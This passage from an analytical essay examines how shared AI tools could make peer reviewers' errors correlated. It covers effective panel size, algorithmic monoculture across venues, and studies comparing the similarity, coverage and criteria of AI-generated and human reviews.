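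Lee accepts the objection that good reasons for disagreeing are no comfort to an author whose paper happened to go to the wrong three reviewers. Even if every reviewer is reasonable, the decision can still depend on which ones the editor picked. She leaves open how much of the disagreement is reasonable, and says that someone would have to read the reviews to find out.

The value of a disagreement depends largely on how the area chair uses the reviews. Averaging three scores hides the reasons for a disagreement, even when they are sound. If the chair reads that the first reviewer doubts the proof and the second admires the application, the chair has two useful facts and can check the proof. Cortes and Lawrence suggest separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which the programme committee would combine according to an agreed rule. That would make the weighting consistent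 without asking reviewers to notice the same things in a paper.

### What a panel gains from different mistakes

A little arithmetic shows when agreement improves a decision. Suppose a paper deserves a score $q$, and reviewer $i$ gives it

$$q + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is a bias that all reviewers share and $e_i$ is the reviewer's individual error. The individual errors average zero and have variance $s^2$, and any two reviewers' errors have correlation $r$. This is the error correlation, which differs from the correlation between scores discussed for ICML, because two reviewers' scores also rise and fall together when both are right.

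When $n$ reviewers' scores are averaged, the variance of the average error has $n$ terms of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $rs^2$, all divided by $n^2$. Adding the square of the bias gives the panel's mean squared error:

$$b^2 + s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

More reviewers reduce only the last term. They cannot remove the shared bias or the part of their errors that they have in common. The effective number of reviewers, meaning how many independent reviewers would give the same precision, is

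$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, four reviewers are worth 2.5 independent ones, and even a hundred are worth fewer than five.

Now suppose a venue gives all four reviewers an AI tool. The tool makes each reviewer more accurate, but they also pick up some of its mistakes. The numbers below are invented, for a case where the reviewers have no shared bias.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
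|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual errors ($s$) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Error correlation ($r$) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean squared error of one reviewer | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Effective number of reviewers | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Mean squared error of the panel | 0.40 | 0.448 |
| Expected variance of scores within the panel | 0.80 | 0.256 |

The panel has become 12% worse even though every reviewer has improved by about a third. It breaks even when the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.5, and below that the tool helps the panel too.

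People might not notice that the panel has become less accurate, because its scores also agree more. The variance that an area chair can see among the four scores is on average $s^2(1-r)$. It falls by more than two thirds (last row), which makes the panel look far more certain.

Shared bias can reverse the result. Suppose reviewers undervalue replication studies by 0.3 points, and the tool corrects this. Without the tool, the panel's error on a replication study is $0.09 + 0.40 = 0.49$, which is higher than the 0.448 with the tool. With these numbers, removing a bias larger than about 0.22 points reduces the error by more than the extra correlation increases it. But a tool can introduce a bias too. A bias matters most when it affects only one kind of paper, since a conference that accepts the top quarter will choose the same papers if every score is 0.3 points too high.

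Even if all four reviewers copied a model, the panel would also be more accurate than the original one if the model's error variance were below 0.40. This is true even though $r$ would be 1 and the panel would be equivalent to a single reviewer. Independence is valuable only while individual judgements are inaccurate enough to need averaging.

The formula assumes that a correct score exists, but Lee would deny this for much of what reviewers disagree about. The formula applies best to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the evidence supports a claim, or to overall scores once a venue has decided how to weigh its criteria.

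Nobody knows $s$ and $r$ for a real panel, and repeating the NeurIPS experiments would not reveal them. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variation in calibrated scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer, and they called the shared half the paper's "objective quality". But the shared half would also include any mistake that all reviewers make. If both committees used the same tool and adopted the same errors, they would disagree less, and the result would look like an improvement. Researchers would need papers with known faults to estimate error correlation, as in the test for anchoring.

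Such estimates are easier to get for panels of AI models that grade answers with known solutions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same idea of effective sample size to these panels. Its nine models together carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single model did better than the panel's majority vote.

A panel also does more than average opinions, because one reviewer who spots a fatal error can be enough. In the medical trials described earlier, reviewers found roughly a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If four reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding a given error, at least one would find it 76% of the time. AAAI's AI reviewer found 64% of the errors planted in its test, so four reviewers who only repeated its findings would do worse than four working without it. If they read the AI review and still searched as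 hard as before, the figure would rise to 91%. Real reviewers would fall short of 76% and 91% because some errors are hard for everyone to see, but an AI review would still help much more if they kept looking for errors themselves.

### The monoculture argument

The same problem can arise between venues. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their mistakes coincide. The best-known formal argument against it comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, who studied companies choosing job applicants. For journals and conferences it would run as follows:

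1. Each venue can rely on its own reviewers or on an AI tool that other venues also use.
2. The tool is more accurate than any one venue's reviewers, so each venue has reason to adopt it.
3. Venues that use the tool make the same mistakes, while separate groups of reviewers make different ones.
4. When mistakes differ, one venue can pick up a good paper that another has overlooked.
5. So if all venues adopt the tool, the field may publish worse papers overall, although each venue made a sensible choice.

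Kleinberg and Raghavan model two companies that hire one applicant each, in random order. Each company uses either its own ranking or a shared, more accurate one. If both use the shared ranking, the second company has to take that ranking's second choice. If the second company used its own ranking, it could often take its first choice, and under certain conditions the first choice of a new ranking is better on average than the second choice of the one already used. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under those conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both companies will adopt and that leaves them worse off in total.

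The proof shows that sharing a ranking can cause a loss, but not that it usually does. The loss is about 4% in one example and about 0.2% in another, with three companies. Sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and under some conditions a company does better by sharing its competitor's ranking. The loss disappears if the shared ranking is accurate enough.

One objection to premise 3 is that human reviewers also share mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that people's errors are already correlated because they share culture and some information. Reviewers in one field have read the same papers and follow the same fashions. So the tool has to be compared with a venue's actual reviewers, whose $r$ is well above zero. Baumann and colleagues did find that AI reviewers' scores correlated more with one another than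 with human scores. But *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement "can virtually disappear" when the analyst chooses a different baseline for how much the models ought to agree.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a shared tool need not contain only one opinion. In their simulations of hiring, companies with separate rankings chose better candidates than companies that shared one equally accurate ranking, but a shared ranking that averaged the separate ones did best. A venue could likewise combine several models or prompts. This would help only to the extent that their judgements differ, and results from the nine AI judges suggest that different models may differ less than one would hope. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt whether such combinations are practical, since someone would have to pay for all the separate work.

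A third objection is that the harm has a limit. Robert Kleinberg (not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that when companies choose their own sources of advice, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable. This guarantee is only mildly comforting, because losing half would be a disaster for a scientific field, but the examples in the 2021 paper suggest much smaller losses.

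The guarantee also requires that, for any two candidates, each source of advice is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as sources violate this condition, and disappears if they can violate it without limit. A model that reliably ranked unconventional papers below mediocre ones, which is what critics of AI reviewing fear most, would violate it.

Companies and reviewers also have different incentives. A company profits from finding good applicants its competitors have overlooked, which gives it a reason to look for new information. A journal editor has some of this motive, but an anonymous reviewer has almost none, because nobody rewards the one person on a panel who recognised an important paper. So competition probably limits monoculture less in peer review than in hiring.

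### Second chances at other venues

Authors usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which is one of the main protections against bad luck. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at each of three venues. If the verdicts are independent, the probability that at least one venue accepts it is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. If all three venues rely on the same judgement, the probability stays at 30%, however often the authors resubmit.

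Rejected papers do get published this way. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other venues, including 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. One rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Some authors will have improved their papers in the meantime, so this does not prove that the first verdicts were wrong.

Independent verdicts help bad papers as well as good ones. A flawed paper with a 10% chance of acceptance at each of three venues gets into at least one 27% of the time, compared with 10% if the verdicts always coincide. The extra chances are worth keeping if researchers in a field would rather publish some bad work than lose some good work, and disciplines differ on this.

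The drop from 66% to 30% also assumes that venues keep their standards fixed. As Hedden and Raghavan point out about jobs, if the number of places stays the same, so does the number of people left out. A conference with a programme to fill would accept papers further down the shared ranking, so about as many papers would be accepted as before. Separate judgements leave out some weak papers and some unlucky ones, whereas a shared judgement leaves out whatever the model ranks lowest, at every venue. An online journal with no page limit and a fixed standard would be closer to the original example.

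Even when verdicts are independent, adding venues does not always improve selection. Hedden and Raghavan describe a result by Peng and Garg about companies that each rank applicants separately. As the number of companies grows, they end up hiring only the best applicants if very large errors are rare enough. If large errors are common, the outcome approaches a lottery, because jobs go to people whom some company has greatly overestimated. Frequently resubmitting papers to careless reviewers could have a similar effect.

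The value of disagreement also depends on how many leading venues a discipline has and how often they accept papers. Lee reports that astrophysics and physics have few leading journals, but these accept 75–90% of submissions, so one unlucky review does little lasting damage. Psychology and philosophy have high rejection rates but many good journals to try. Authors are more vulnerable in a field with both few leading venues and low acceptance rates, which roughly describes machine learning. If its main conferences all gave reviewers the same tool, resubmitting would help authors less, because the new reviews would be less independent of the old ones.

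More uniform reviewing might hurt some researchers more than others. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that correlated rankings make matching more efficient overall, but inequality can grow when the correlation is higher for some groups than for others. For instance, if AI tools agreed more closely about theory papers than about applied ones, a rejected theorist would have less to gain from submitting elsewhere than a rejected applied researcher.

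### Backing different approaches

Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that monoculture discourages exploration. They simulated people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each picking the one with the better record so far. If a few bad early results made the better option look worse, people stopped choosing it and never learned their mistake. This happened more often when everyone shared the same information than when several groups kept separate records, because one group could keep choosing an option that another had abandoned.

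The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community can do better by dividing its efforts between rival approaches, even if everyone agrees which is more promising. If nine laboratories are already pursuing the favoured approach, a tenth may add very little by joining them but might discover something by trying the alternative. A reviewer who asks only whether each paper takes the most promising approach could therefore judge every paper correctly and still leave the field with too few approaches.

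Scientists have some reason to divide their work among competing approaches. Michael Strevens argued that because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, a researcher may prefer a less crowded approach with a smaller chance of success. But this incentive only works if journals will publish the early, unimpressive results of the less crowded approach. If reviewers at every journal share a low opinion of it, a young researcher would be unwise to take the risk.

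Kevin Zollman used models much like the one above to study how scientists share results. Communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on an answer faster but were more likely to get it wrong. His historical example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in stomach samples, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be largely correct. A few more editors and reviewers willing to back an unfashionable hypothesis might have helped.

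Zollman also found that diversity can last too long. Scientists who are both isolated and stubborn keep pursuing an approach after the evidence shows it is bad. Reviewers who back different approaches are useful while it is unclear which is best, which is mainly the case when they judge significance and promise. But once one reviewer has found a gap in a proof and the others have confirmed it, the panel gains nothing from a member who still scores the proof as sound.

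## How alike AI reviews are

How much a panel loses by sharing an AI tool depends partly on how often AI reviews repeat one another. AI reviews could share wording without raising the same points or reaching the same verdicts.

### Similar wording

The early evidence concerned vocabulary. Liang and colleagues (2024), as cited in *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), estimated that up to 16.9% of reviews at top AI conferences showed signs of AI modification, and saw rapid growth in the adjectives that LLMs favour. *PRAIB* itself found that ICLR and NeurIPS reviews became harder to read after ChatGPT's release. These changes in the style of a whole field's reviews don't show that two reviews of the same paper have become more alike.

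Baumann and colleagues measured similarity directly. The list of numbers that represents each review, called an embedding, is a vector, and reviews with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two reviews $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

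They applied this to the ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram had labelled, comparing the fully AI-generated reviews with all the others, including AI-assisted ones. They also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the conference's papers in a simulation.

| What they compared | AI reviews | Other reviews | Chance that the AI figure is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews of different papers | 0.486 | 0.467 | 58% |
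| The same, for reviews of similar length | 0.480 | 0.471 | 54% |
| The same, weaknesses and questions only | 0.495 | 0.471 | 60% |
| Simulated reviews of the same paper | 0.882 | 0.811 | 85% |
| The same, weaknesses and questions only | 0.835 | 0.658 | 91% |

The last column is a rough conversion of the published effect sizes. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen AI figure is higher than a randomly chosen figure from the other group, so 50% would mean no difference.

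The first three rows compare reviews of different papers, so they show how generic the reviews are. AI-generated reviews at ICLR were slightly more generic than other reviews, but about half of the gap disappeared when Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of similar length. The gap appeared in all 21 of the conference's subject areas, although it was close to zero in causal reasoning.

The gap was much larger in the simulation, which compared reviews of the same paper, the comparison that matters to a panel. Baumann and colleagues describe this gap as an 8.7% increase, but percentages mean little on this scale because even human reviews of unrelated papers score 0.47.

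Part of the gap comes from the set-up. Both models received the same long prompt and often reused phrases. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. Among real AI-generated reviews at ICLR, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, close to the 0.5% for other reviews. ICLR's reviewers presumably used many models and prompts, which seems to have prevented most of the repetition. A conference that gave all its reviewers one tool would be more like the simulation.

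The measure also mixes style with substance. Two reviews that disagree about whether the proof of Lemma 2 is correct would probably score as very similar, since they share a subject and nearly all their words. Two reviewers with the same objection could score as less similar if one wrote a terse list and the other an essay. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not directly capture how much arguments or verdicts vary.

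To partly correct for this, they dropped the summary and the strengths, where any two reviews of a paper are bound to overlap. Human reviews then became much less alike (similarity fell from 0.811 to 0.658), while the AI reviews hardly changed. So the AI reviews are also alike in their criticisms, but some of that similarity may come from stock phrases, such as requests for "more details". Comparing the individual criticisms would show whether the AI reviews identify the same problems.

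### The same points

*AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, describes two reviewer reports on one paper that had a remarkably similar structure. Both ended with a suggestion about the paper's ethical contribution, which the author had already discussed in a full paragraph. Their advice on the econometrics, however, conflicted. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that reports can be alike in structure and still disagree on technical substance.

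In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers' points overlapped with one another 21% of the time, compared with 3% for the human reviewers, so the AI reviews were more alike by this measure, although most of their points still differed.

The low human figure fits Fiske and Fogg's finding that psychology reviewers mostly wrote about different things. A second human review therefore adds a lot of new material, more than a second AI review does, at least if all the points are worth making.

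Tests with planted errors show how much several models add to the best one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system caught 71 of 100 errors and all the systems together caught 93, so the others found about three quarters of the errors the best one missed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% and all the models together caught 83.3%, so the others found only about two fifths of the errors the best one missed. A single independent reviewer who caught 41% of the errors would have added as much as those other models combined.

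*Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared the errors that six reviewing systems found in astrophysics papers. The systems tended to catch the same errors, but far from always. The correlation between any two systems' detections was between 0.2 and 0.54. Unrelated detections would have a correlation of zero, but two systems could still agree often by chance if both caught most errors. For example, systems that catch 80% and 91% of errors would both catch or both miss about 75% of them.

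Some of this overlap arises because certain errors are hard for everybody, not because the systems share training. The seven errors that every system missed in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were all omissions, where the tester had deleted information from the paper. People may well miss those too, since a reader has to know what should be there. Without human reviewers reading the same altered papers, these tests can't show how much of the overlap is specific to AI.

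Models' reviews also differ in which parts of a paper they cover. Żurawicki and colleagues had five models review 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and checked which reviews engaged with the mathematics. GPT-5's reviews did so 76% of the time, compared with 43% for human reviewers and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.

AI reviews share a clearer weakness in judging the paper as a whole. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other paper-level issues. AAAI's survey respondents also complained that AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly. Several AI reviews of one paper could therefore together cover its details thoroughly and still contain little about whether the work was worth doing.

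### Eight models as a panel

The largest study of both the points reviews make and the verdicts they reach is *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, December 2026). In it, panels of up to eight LLMs reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The models came from eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. The study covers the initial reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the area chair's decision, and compares each stage with the human record.

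Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

The formula for the effective number of reviewers gives a rough check that these figures are consistent. If human reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.15 (an assumed value) and one model is as accurate as one person, then a panel of eight models worth 2.4 to 3.0 humans implies a correlation of about 0.35 to 0.43 between the models' errors, which is between two and three times the human value.

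Together, the eight models' reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Human reviewers also miss most of one another's points. Fichtl and colleagues found that an individual human review at ICLR reproduced 27% of the pooled human concerns, while a single GPT review, with its much longer list, reproduced 52%. The 53% to 67% covered by the eight models would be a modest improvement on a single model's 52%, but the two studies used different papers and different ways of matching points, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

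In the later stages, reading one another's reviews also brought the models' ratings closer together, but not closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Stelmakh and colleagues similarly found at ICML 2020 that discussion brings human reviewers' scores closer together.

Nine models then acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human ones. The gap probably overstates the harm, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, so models that read them were more likely to reach the same decision, whether or not it was right.

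Mueller reports tests of six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Discouraging conformity was unlikely to solve the problem, because instructions about how to discuss a paper cannot correct mistakes that several models made before the discussion began.

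The study's results depend on its definition of "error" as departure from recorded human judgements. Its main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for valid concerns that only the models raised. If human reviewers undervalue replication studies and the models don't, the models' better judgement will look like a shared mistake. Eight AI reviews are cheap, so a panel of them that scores papers as well as two or three people could still be useful to a conference short of reviewers, provided nobody treats the eight reviews as independent.

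*Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, presented at the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, describes a simulation of review panels that mixed humans and LLMs, based on data from a large computer science conference. The LLM reviews were more positive and more homogeneous than the human ones. As the LLM share of the panel grew, acceptances rose and shifted from foundational and critical work towards application-focused topics. The abstract gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

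### What the score correlations mean

Human reviewers' agreement with one another helps to put in perspective Baumann and colleagues' finding that AI scores correlate more with each other than with human ones:

| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between their scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 |
| Two humans, same 60 papers | 0.14 |
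| Two humans, all of ICLR 2026 | 0.18 |

GPT's scores were closer to a human reviewer's than a second human's were, and Claude's were about as close. The weak correlation between AI and human scores therefore mostly reflects noise in the human scores.

The correlation of 0.49 between the two models suggests that they share something human reviewers don't. If the models resembled each other only because both picked up whatever human reviewers have in common, their expected correlation would be the product of their correlations with humans, divided by the correlation between two humans, or about $0.26 \times 0.12 / 0.14 = 0.22$. The observed correlation is more than twice that, though all of these estimates are imprecise because they come from only 60 papers.

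The models might share a bias, such as favouring confident prose, or an ability, such as noticing statistical mistakes that people overlook. A shared ability is plausible, given how many planted errors human reviewers missed in the medical trials. Scores alone can't distinguish the two, so a study would have to examine the papers on which the models agree with each other but disagree with the human reviewers.

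### Do human scores predict acceptance better?

Baumann and colleagues offer another argument that the models' agreement has a downside. They tested how well AI and human scores predicted acceptance for the 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one AI-generated review and one other review. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. It was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI scores.

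This comparison does not account for the number of reviews. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and 21% of reviews were AI-generated, so a typical paper in this group had more human scores than AI scores. An average of three noisy scores predicts a decision better than one does, whoever wrote them. To address this, Baumann and colleagues repeated the test on the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind. The figures were then 0.798 and 0.751, so the gap shrank by more than half. Requiring two of each also selects a different set of papers, but the number of reviews probably explains much of the change.

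The second problem is that the scores helped determine the decisions they were supposed to predict. This applies to both kinds of review, because the AI-generated ones were real reviews that reviewers had submitted and area chairs had read. If area chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, those scores would predict decisions less well even if they were just as accurate. Reviewers who submit AI-generated reviews may also defend their scores less in the discussion.

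The remaining gap mainly shows that human-written reviews had somewhat more influence, or came from reviewers whose views prevailed. Baumann and colleagues treat it as an example of the practical harm of monoculture, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The best predictor was the average of all the reviews (0.879 on the stricter set), as expected when every review contributes to the decision.

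A cleaner test would use scores that could not have affected the outcome. *PaperScorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 predicted ICLR decisions with an AUC of 0.693, and that a model trained for the task reached 0.759. To get a comparable human figure, one could use an experiment like NeurIPS 2021 and measure how well one committee's scores predict the other committee's decisions.

### Models that disagree

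In several studies, AI reviewers reached very different verdicts, which seems to contradict the idea that they judge papers alike. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Three of them each gave at least 96% of the papers a "weak accept" or better, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for between 7% and 17%. The four models that Hamroun tested differed almost as widely.

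AI models can rank papers similarly but differ in how severely they judge them. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared twenty recent models and found two versions of Claude Opus that ranked papers in a similar order (correlation 0.73) but differed by 44 percentage points in the share they would accept. If a conference used one version to score every paper and accepted the top quarter, the choice of version would matter much less than the 44-point gap suggests. But if reviewers used different versions, a paper's chances would depend on which version its reviewers had.

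In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, the correlation between two models' rankings also varied, from 0.15 to 0.66 depending on the pair. Models at the low end agree about as little as two human reviewers do, so not all AI reviewers are interchangeable.

The same model can also score the same paper differently from one review to the next. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on an October 2026 study by Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, who had models review each of 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

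Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard, though Voss treats missing it as a failure of basic reliability. If every paper were equally unstable, a model that gave ten identical scores to 56.5% of papers would give its usual score about 94% of the time on any one run. Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. *PaperScorer* describes GPT-5.4 as almost deterministic when it judged the same papers twice, but Gemini 3.1 Pro varied noticeably.

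### How unstable scores and shared blind spots coexist

An AI reviewer's score can be off because of random variation between runs, because the model is generally harsh or lenient, or because it misjudges a particular paper. Only the last of these is a blind spot. The invented scores below show all three at once:

| | Score deserved | Lenient model, two runs | Harsh model, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
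| Sound paper | 6 | 7, 6 | 5, 4 |
| Paper with a flaw that neither model notices | 3 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 |

Each model's score changes by a point between runs, and the two models differ by two points on average. Yet each model gives the flawed paper the same average score as the sound one. Averaging more runs would remove the random variation, and a different threshold would correct for harshness, but neither would separate the two papers.

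*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) shows the first two parts of this in real data. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, scored 11,513 papers from their abstracts, and the rankings from separate runs correlated at only 0.36. In a smaller test with repeated runs, averaging made the scores less noisy but barely changed their agreement with the real decisions, which stayed at about 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores were too high, so the model rejected too few papers. Moving the threshold to reject the right share raised agreement to 0.29, even with a single run.

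Random variation can also hide shared errors, because it lowers the measured correlation between models. Models would probably look more alike if researchers averaged many runs of each instead of using a single run. When several reviewers consult the same model and get slightly different scores, the differences look like independent disagreement to the area chair. These differences contain no information about the paper, unlike a dispute between a statistician and a subject specialist.

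### From AI reviews to assisted reviewers

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reviews written by models, which some reviewers submit. Of the 14,174 ICLR 2026 papers in Baumann and colleagues' acceptance analysis, 8,108 had at least one AI-generated review. If AI-generated reviews were distributed at random, about a fifth of papers with four reviews would have two or more of them. The similarity between AI reviews directly affects the panels for those papers.

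Much less is known about reviewers who read the paper themselves and then get help from an AI. They might filter out the AI's generic remarks and keep their own main objection, so their reviews could stay as varied as before. Or they might all adopt the AI's same three or four prominent points. Baumann and colleagues warn that the similarity they found could emerge "even when humans remain in the loop", but they did not test this.

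No published study appears to have compared how varied human reviewers' points and verdicts are with and without AI assistance. Neither the ICML trial by Kim and colleagues nor the ICLR trial of the feedback agent did so.

Baumann and colleagues' data could provide a first answer. They grouped AI-assisted reviews with human-written ones, although Pangram distinguishes the two. Separating them and comparing reviews of the same paper would show whether assisted reviews are closer to human-written or AI-written ones. Because reviewers choose whether to use AI, the result would not prove that the assistance caused any difference.

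The NeurIPS 2026 experiment avoids that problem by assigning the AI help at random. Area chairs will judge the quality of the reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. To test diversity, the organisers would also need papers with at least two reviewers who had the same kind of AI help, and someone to record which problems each reviewer raised.

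## The criteria AI reviewers favour and how authors respond

If AI tools make reviewers more alike, the effect on science depends on which criteria the reviewers come to share. A field might benefit if all its reviewers became stricter about statistical errors, but not if they all stopped asking whether a result was new. Machine-favoured criteria are the qualities that AI reviewers mention or reward more than expert reviewers do. Studies need to test separately what a model mentions and what it rewards, because it can fill a review with comments about methods and still give a score that depends partly on the paper's prose.

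### What AI reviewers comment on

Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Blind Spots*, compared expert and AI comments on 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. They took each area chair's summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses and added details from the individual reviews, which gave 3,657 expert comments. Eight models, including GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, then reviewed the same papers. Another model labelled each comment as being about validity, novelty, clarity or impact, and its labels agreed well with human labels.

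When criticising papers, all eight models concentrated on technical validity and largely neglected novelty, though they did praise it. For three of the models, Shin and colleagues report how closely the comments on novelty matched those of the experts, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.66 for strengths, but only 0.12, 0.12 and 0.01 for weaknesses. One likely reason is that the models received only the paper, in which the authors usually argue that their idea is new. Disputing that requires knowing the earlier work. AAAI's system had web search, which should help, but respondents still complained about its judgement of novelty.

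After Shin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on their review data, the overall mix of topics in its reviews came much closer to the experts'. But the trained model did worse than all eight standard models at raising the right topics for each paper. A venue could therefore correct a tool's average emphasis and still get the wrong criticisms of individual papers.

The study probably exaggerates the gap between experts and AI on novelty. Area chairs had filtered the expert comments, but not the AI comments, when explaining rejections, and lack of novelty is a common reason to reject a paper.

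Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, used the comments of individual reviewers instead, on 1,441 accepted and rejected papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. They compared these with reviews by GPT-5-mini and sorted all the comments into eight themes. The largest differences were:

| Share of comments | Human reviewers | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths: novelty of the design | 29% | 17% |
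| Strengths: rigour of the experiments | 29% | 40% |
| Strengths: clear presentation | 15% | 5% |
| Weaknesses: technical implementation | 24% | 31% |
| Weaknesses: unclear presentation | 24% | 5% |

Here too the AI paid more attention to technical matters, but the two studies differ on how often reviews cite a lack of novelty as a weakness. In Zhu and colleagues' data, it made up less than 5% of the weaknesses in both human and AI reviews. This share may be low partly because they counted "missing related work" as a presentation problem, although a reviewer who lists missing papers often means that the idea is not new.

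*PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms used by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 with those used by human reviewers. It found that the models prioritised theory, while people emphasised methods and experiments.

The emphasis also depends on the model. In the tests by Żurawicki and colleagues, when the human review had not engaged with a paper's mathematics, GPT-5 still did so more than two thirds of the time, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3. A conference that switched from one model to the other could change how much attention proofs receive without changing its reviewer guidelines.

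### Whether assisted reviewers shift too

All these comparisons concern reviews that models wrote, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, studied the reviews that reviewers submitted. They used word frequencies to identify 9,775 probably AI-assisted reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, and 5,884 from NeurIPS 2023 and 2024. An automatic classifier then labelled each sentence by the aspect of the paper it discussed. For comparison, they took equal numbers of reviews from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, written before ChatGPT's release.

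The AI-assisted reviews at ICLR mentioned originality and clarity considerably less often and gave more space to summarising the paper. Little changed at NeurIPS, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because most of the public NeurIPS reviews are of accepted papers.

The ICLR comparison does not separate the effect of AI use from changes over time. Mentions of originality fell across all reviews at both conferences after 2023, so although the result fits the fear that AI help draws attention away from originality, the AI-assisted reviews may only reflect a general trend. Comparing them with unflagged reviews from the same year would be fairer. Wu and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether AI-assisted ICLR reviews discuss replicability more or less.

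Wu and colleagues then tested whether the number of times an AI-assisted review mentioned an aspect was related to its score. The correlations were tiny, between −0.05 and 0.06, which they take as a sign that AI help does not substantially influence verdicts. That doesn't follow, because the counts combine praise and criticism. A review that calls a paper original and one that calls it unoriginal each count as one mention of originality. The test also leaves out unassisted reviews, so it can't show what difference the AI made.

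### Useful emphasis and distortion

Concentrating on methods is easy to defend. Human reviewers missed most of the planted errors in the medical trials described earlier, so a tool that made them check the experiments more carefully would probably improve their reports. But a reviewer who works through ten technical comments from a tool may never consider whether the result matters.

Zhu and colleagues propose that the AI flag problems such as missing baselines (comparisons with existing methods) while the reviewer answers separate questions about novelty and impact. This would make a narrow tool useful, provided the reviewer has a view on novelty. Shin and colleagues worry that junior reviewers might mistake the AI's narrower assessment for a complete one.

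An emphasis becomes a distortion when the score depends on something unrelated to the quality of the work. The clearest case is scoring a paper higher because its authors are from a prestigious institution, a bias that Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) report in AI reviewers. Researchers can test for this by changing only the affiliation on a paper and checking whether the score changes.

Polished prose helps readers check an argument, but it can also make a weak argument look stronger. If AI reviewers reward polish for its own sake, they will probably favour papers that an AI helped to write.

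### AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers

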